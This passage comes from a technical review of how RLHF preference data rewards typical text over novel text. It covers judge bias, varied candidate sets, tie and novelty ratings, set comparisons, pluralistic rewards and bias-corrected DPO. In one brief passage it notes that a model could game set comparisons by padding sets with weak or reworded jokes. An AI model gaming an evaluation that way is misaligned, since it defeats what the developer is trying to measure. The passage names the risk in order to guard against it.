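The studies use different baselines, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether model judges favor predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared trained judges with their own base models. A judge could favor predictable text more than people do both before and after post-training, without post-training strengthening that preference. OLMo-2's base model already leaned toward predictable stories.

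If that pattern is common, a judge's preference for familiar text comes mainly from pretraining, not from annotators. Results from Zephyr also hint at this. Its DPO training used UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels and the more typical response won somewhat more than half the time, yet the Zephyr judge moved away from predictable stories. This weakens the argument that annotators' preference reached models such as Olmo 3 indirectly, through the models that judged or wrote their training examples, because a judge could favor typical text without inheriting that from them.

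Reward models differ because they learn directly from recorded choices. They can turn a slight regularity into a strong preference, and they may favor typical text because it is associated with quality. But no study here measured α both in a set of human choices and in a reward model trained on them, so how much reward models amplify the preference for typicality itself remains unknown.

Replacing annotators with models may also change what counts as typical. Text is familiar to people when they have often read similar human writing, but to a model judge when the model would be likely to generate something similar. This might help explain why lighthouse keepers named Elias are common in stories by models but rare in human fiction. A judge that favors text like its own output would give such stories higher scores, even if human readers did not find them typical.

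## How preference data could be collected to reward novelty and coverage

A developer who wants more varied outputs could change the preference data used to train the reward model. The data depend on who the annotators are, which responses they see, what question they answer, and how the developer processes their answers. Researchers have tried changing each of these, but they have rarely measured whether a model trained on the new data gives more varied answers of the same quality.

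### Showing annotators more varied responses

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how much a lack of variety among candidate responses limits what models can learn from preference data. This Meta team, which first released the work in July 2025, is separate from the Zhang, Yu and colleagues who proposed the typicality hypothesis.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, with four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three by hand, two with opposing values and one that balanced them. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. For the analysis, they placed people on two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from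 survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression.

People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The other 59% may still like the models' answers, because this calculation left out every case where someone chose the default Llama response.

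The narrow range also affects candidate sets. When the researchers drew four responses independently from one model, the set included at least one with traditional values 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single answer, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. In this method, called negatively correlated sampling, including one response makes similar ones less likely. With independent draws, annotators would have to read at least 23 responses per prompt, instead of four, to reach 60% coverage of traditional values.

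To test whether varied candidates help models learn, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 models. They compared responses drawn independently from one model, the original responses from all 21, and responses from one model given the diverse-values request. A GPT-4o judge picked the response in each pair that better fit a chosen value. The researchers then steered two Llama models toward that value with four methods: examples in the prompt, SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

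None of the four methods worked well with independently drawn responses, even those from 21 models. After fine-tuning, the new model beat the original only about as often as chance. With the diverse-values responses, it won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Results improved even for the secular values that models already tended to express. If all the candidates are secular, choosing the most secular one is close to guessing, so a model learns very little from the choices.

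The experiment shows that models can learn a preference more easily from varied candidates, but it doesn't show that the models' outputs become more varied, because the researchers trained each model toward a single value. It also provides no evidence about annotators' taste, since a model judge made the choices.

The team then collected human choices with the same technique. Their public dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

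Varied candidates mainly address the diversity that may be lost before annotators choose, because the models that write the candidates already produce a narrow range of responses. They don't remove annotators' bias toward typical text, and they can increase its influence because varied candidates can differ more in typicality. Suppose four responses are equally good, but one has an average log-likelihood 0.4 nats per token higher than the others. With the α of 0.57 estimated from HelpSteer, about 30% of annotators would choose it and 23.5% would choose each of the others. If all four were equally typical, 25% would choose each.

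In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, annotators saw three responses from the diverse-values technique and one default Llama response, which is probably the most typical of the four. To help measure typicality bias, researchers could check whether annotators chose the default response more often than its quality explains.

Asking a model for variety takes little effort, but it can lower quality. The model may produce caricatures of a religious or a secular person, much as Zephyr wrote melodrama when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked it for improbable stories. A reward model trained on such candidates could learn to give unusual responses low scores, even when they are good.

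### Asking about novelty, acceptability and ties

When raters are asked "Which response is better?", their single answer combines novelty, quality and ease of reading. Rating each separately would help show whether conventional responses win because they are better. A developer could see, for example, that a joke won because it was clear rather than new, and could reward novelty only among jokes that are also good.

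*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of training on creativity ratings. The researchers collected more than 200,000 responses that people had written for over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of uses for an everyday object. At least two raters had scored each response for creativity. The researchers formed 42,058 pairs of English responses, treated the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

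The raters gave a single creativity score, so the researchers computed a score for each trait separately. They measured novelty and diversity from similarity of meaning, surprise from perplexity, and quality with an existing reward model. In training, they gave more weight to pairs whose preferred response scored high on the trait they wanted to encourage.

Even ordinary DPO on these pairs, without the weights, produced more novel, diverse and surprising responses than the original models or GPT-4o did. This may be partly because raters judged creativity, but people also wrote the responses, so the training text was probably more varied than a model's. Comparing creativity ratings with ordinary preferences for the same responses would separate these explanations.

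Most of the weighted versions did even better on the traits they targeted. In 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task, people found the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than all four models it was tested against. Adding a weight for quality raised quality but reduced the gains in the other traits.

The evidence that quality held up is weak, because the main quality score came from a reward model trained on the same creativity ratings. On the separate NoveltyBench test, the SFT-only model scored higher on quality than the creativity-weighted models. The weighted models also gave unsafe or toxic responses more often, even when the prompt did not invite them. Some of the data came from tests of malevolent creativity, so the problem may come partly from those examples.

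Rewarding novelty alone encourages nonsense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), 26 professional writers judged whether expressions in short passages were novel, made sense and suited the passage. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model judge, which scores five proposed uses for an object and must not count impossible or irrelevant ones as creative. This rule is useful because model judges can misapply the word "creative", as the scrambled stories showed.

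These safeguards don't catch ideas that seem new only on first reading, such as the story of Elias in his lighthouse. Showing annotators a few of the model's usual answers to the same prompt would help them judge novelty, but they would have more to read.

Another option is to let annotators accept as many responses as they like. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia mark three responses to each prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. Keeping only the top response would have discarded the others.

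The 79% shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice can't record. It doesn't show that people agreed, although the researchers describe these extra responses as a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support.

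Letting annotators mark ties helps in a similar way. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and 40 of 100 annotators have a real favorite, split evenly between the two. The other 60 have no preference, but if they have to choose, 36 pick the more familiar joke, so it wins 56 to 44. If those 60 can choose "about the same" instead, the result is 20 to 20 with 60 ties, and a model trained on it would learn no preference.

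Standard DPO does not account for ties. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs whose responses were too similar in quality. The paper replaces the Bradley-Terry model with older statistical models that also predict ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports better reward models when training includes ties, but human data with ties were so scarce that the researchers used a language model to label them.

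A tie button works only if annotators notice that they have no preference. Someone who finds the familiar joke slightly funnier because it reads easily will still choose it. Annotators can also press the button to avoid thinking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering an "unsure" option and tracking how often annotators use it, without penalizing them for it. Frequent use may mean the criteria are vague. "Unsure" and "about the same" should be separate buttons, since an annotator who can't tell which joke is better hasn't judged them equal.

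### Comparing whole sets

None of these questions measures whether a model repeats itself. Annotators for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) saw six responses together but rated the quality of each one separately, so six copies of a good joke would each get a good score.

Comparing sets of responses records repetition directly. For *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), annotators saw four responses from each of two models. They marked each response as valid or invalid, then chose the more diverse set and the better set, with "about the same" as a third option. Pairs of annotators agreed on diversity 38.8% of the time and on quality 41.7% of the time. People who chose at random among the three options would agree about a third of the time.

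Agreement was better in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), where five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.45. If they chose the two sets equally often, two people agreed on about 72% of comparisons. These sets contained single sentences built from the same few concepts, so they were easier to compare than answers to open-ended requests.

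Both studies used the human comparisons for evaluation, not training, but some existing training methods could use set scores. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has a model write several answers at once and rewards it for the number that appear on a list of correct answers, plus a bonus for not repeating any. *Poly-EPO* (2026) scores sets of responses and credits each response for its contribution. If a set already contains the mugged-coffee joke, a second copy adds nothing and earns no credit, however much annotators like it. Jokes have no list of correct answers, so the score would have to come from human judgments of sets or from a reward model trained on them.

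Set comparison suits the case where annotators judge each response correctly but the collection is still dull. It would also penalize repetition that comes from SFT or from the base model. The main drawback is the extra reading time, since an annotator has to read eight responses instead of two. A model could also game the comparison by filling a set with weak jokes, or by retelling the mugging joke with an espresso, a latte and a cappuccino. Having annotators mark invalid responses first deals with the weakest jokes. Telling them to compare ideas and ignore wording would help with the reworded copies.

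### Choosing annotators and keeping their disagreement

Expert annotators may have different tastes from lay readers, but they are expensive. In one dataset that Marco and colleagues analyzed, three experts judged each of 48 stories on 14 yes-or-no questions about creativity. This took over 2,000 judgments from creative writing professors, literary agents and trained writers, and Marco and colleagues describe the process as slow and hard to scale. A developer could have experts judge a small sample and use their judgments to check whether lay annotators reject good unusual work. But experts have their own conventions, so relying on them alone could replace one typical style with another.

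Collecting several judgments per item shows whether people disagree, but a fixed budget then covers fewer items. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 preferences for each pair, and the same budget would have covered 25 times as many pairs with one judgment each. Even 25 people are too few to measure a small preference on a single pair, since a true 50 to 50 split will often come out as 60 to 40 by chance. But they are enough to distinguish pairs that people disagree about from pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way.

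Developers often discard disagreement among raters by keeping only the majority's choice. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared this with other ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on several qualities, then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings using DPO.

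| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave about three times as many examples as the majority vote did, which may explain some of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Training only on responses where all raters agreed probably did badly because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, leaving few examples. In a separate test, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and two-point ratings by 0.198.

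The study measured toxicity, not variety. Nearly everyone wants less toxicity, whereas people who disagree about jokes may simply want different ones. For such disagreements, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that datasets should keep each annotator's label so that developers can model the differences.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward functions instead of one. For each pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score a response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators prefer the mugging joke to the gap-year joke by 60 to 40, three of five reward functions would score the mugging joke higher. Suppose a developer trains one model on each function, each model always produces the joke its function scores higher, and a program picks a model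 at random for each request. Users would get the mugging joke 60% of the time. Standard training on a single reward, with equal starting odds and a KL coefficient of 0.1, would produce it about 98% of the time.

This addresses how training amplifies majority preferences, but not a bias that annotators share. If annotators would have split 50 to 50 without typicality bias, the five models would still reproduce the biased 60 to 40 split.

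Keeping disagreement in the data also keeps careless answers, which developers can partly detect by repeating some questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. If they had to pick one of two responses, that rate would be consistent with people choosing the response they actually prefer about 80% of the time.

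The researchers found that "slightly better" choices were especially inconsistent and tested models only on the "much better" ones. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it excludes the close comparisons in which typicality may decide the choice.

### One task from prompt to stored record

These designs can work together in one task. Suppose the prompt is "Tell me a joke about coffee." The developer gets the default joke from one request and three more from a second request for jokes built on different ideas. A base model scores each joke's average log-likelihood per token, which annotators don't see. Five annotators then read the four jokes in random order. They mark each one as acceptable or not, rate its novelty and funniness from 1 to 5, and choose a favorite, "about the same" or "unsure". The stored record might look like this:

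| Joke | Log-likelihood per token | Accepted by | Novelty | Funniness | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee gets mugged (default) | −0.9 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Latte in therapy | −1.2 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Cold brew's gap year | −1.4 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Espresso files its taxes in blue | −2.6 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

The fifth annotator chose "about the same". The record also includes each person's separate answers, an anonymous identifier, the order of the jokes and the time taken.

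An ordinary dataset would record only that the mugging joke won. The full record shows that three jokes are acceptable and almost equally funny, so a developer could treat them as ties or train the model to use all three.

If the developer adds the novelty and funniness ratings, the nonsensical espresso joke scores 6.4 and the mugging joke 5.6. If the developer multiplies them, the espresso joke still leads, by about 7.7 to 6.8. A model trained on either score would learn to prefer nonsense to an old joke that works. If the developer first removes any joke that most annotators rejected, the espresso joke drops out and the gap-year joke comes first. Annotators may start accepting nonsense too if they learn that novelty earns a bonus, so the developer should not tell them how the scores combine.

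The developer can also ask annotators to compare the same set of four jokes with a set from another model. This comparison reveals repetition across requests, which the table can't show.

The full task costs much more than a simple choice. Community Alignment paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, a simple choice costs about $0.47 to $1.50 if it takes one minute. If five people each spend four minutes on the full task, it costs about $9 to $30 per prompt, or 20 times as much. A developer could reserve the full task for requests with many good answers and use simple choices for questions like how to reset a router.

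### Correcting the data afterward

Some influences on annotators are hard to remove while collecting data. *compar:IA* notes that people may rate an answer higher if it arrives quickly. The French project publishes its data partly so that others can study and correct such biases later. For typicality, a developer could choose pairs of answers where it can't affect the preference, or estimate its effect and subtract it.

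The simplest approach is to keep only pairs whose responses have nearly the same average log-likelihood per token, so that both get nearly the same bonus for typicality. With an α of 0.57 and a gap of at most 0.1 nats, typicality alone could produce at most about a 51.4 to 48.6 preference split. But if the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, as in the matched HelpSteer pairs, this rule keeps only about 13% of pairs.

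The rule also keeps pairs of one typical and one unusual response out of the reward model's training data, so the model isn't trained to compare the two. Any bias toward familiar text that it has from pretraining could then remain.

*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) recommends the opposite, keeping pairs with large gaps in average log-likelihood because they tend to show clearer preferences. But a bias toward typical text also has the most influence on those pairs. Nobody seems to have published a test of training on likelihood-matched pairs.

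Subtracting an estimated bias allows a developer to keep all the pairs. Ferrara and colleagues, whose proof showed that choices can't reveal the average bias, designed BA-DPO for this purpose in September 2026. For each comparison, it minimizes

−log σ(u + θₖ(δ_chosen − δ_rejected))

Here u is the usual DPO difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. The term δ measures an attribute that the developer has declared a source of bias, such as length, and θₖ is annotator k's bias toward it. The developer estimates θₖ together with the model and discards it after training.

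They have not tried the method on typicality, but it allows a continuous attribute, so average log-likelihood would work. θ would then play the role of α. Suppose two equally good jokes differ by 0.4 nats per token, θ is 0.57, and annotators choose the more typical one 56 times in 100. If the model has no preference yet, each win for the typical joke gets a weight of 0.44 and each win for the unusual joke gets 0.56. The weighted totals are then equal, so the model learns no preference between the jokes.

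One test used simulated annotators built to favor responses signed with certain kinds of name. Ordinary DPO raised the share of these names from about half to at least 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that increase. In another test, with 227 real annotators, DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer and a larger model's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length, with no clear loss of quality.

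Correcting one bias can strengthen another. An existing length correction, used at its published strength, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. BA-DPO removes only the biases a developer declares. If annotators like typical text partly because it sounds confident, a model corrected only for typicality might become more assertive instead.

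A rougher correction is to weight each pair by the winner's surprise, as Ismayilzada and colleagues do in one version of their method. Using the winner's perplexity as the weight multiplies the odds that one response beats the other by the ratio of its perplexity to the other's. This is equivalent to subtracting 1 from α, so an α of 0.57 becomes −0.43 and the model learns to favor unusual text. Ismayilzada and colleagues rescale their scores first, so the change in their models is less regular. The method partly guards against nonsense, because a strange response gains weight only when raters preferred it.

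*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's performance on test questions designed to expose biases, then uses those estimates to weight each pair when retraining the model. Applying this method to typicality bias would require test pairs in which the unusual response is known to be as good as the typical one, and researchers have found such pairs hard to build.

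All of these corrections depend on how much of α a developer counts as bias. Suppose annotators choose a clear, familiar joke over a muddled, unusual one 61 times in 100, and the familiar joke's log-probability is 0.8 nats per token higher. If they choose it only because it is clearer, subtracting 0.57 × 0.8 removes the whole difference in reward, and the model learns that muddled jokes are just as good.

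Small changes in that decision affect the model. By default, BA-DPO treats the entire shared preference as bias and keeps the starting model's odds, including any narrowing from SFT. Suppose a developer instead counts 0.1 of the 0.57 as real quality, and two kinds of story differ by 0.4 nats per token. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the odds of the more typical kind rise by a factor of about 1.5. If the developer counts all 0.57 as quality, the odds rise almost tenfold. A developer can also set a target, such as making unusual stories as common as they are in published fiction, but someone has to choose it.

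Ferrara and colleagues suggest that developers could use a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased to decide how much to subtract for the bias. If the bias concerns length or names, a developer might find such annotators by testing them on pairs that differ only in that feature. But making a joke's wording more or less typical usually changes the joke too, so it is much harder to tell which annotators are unbiased.
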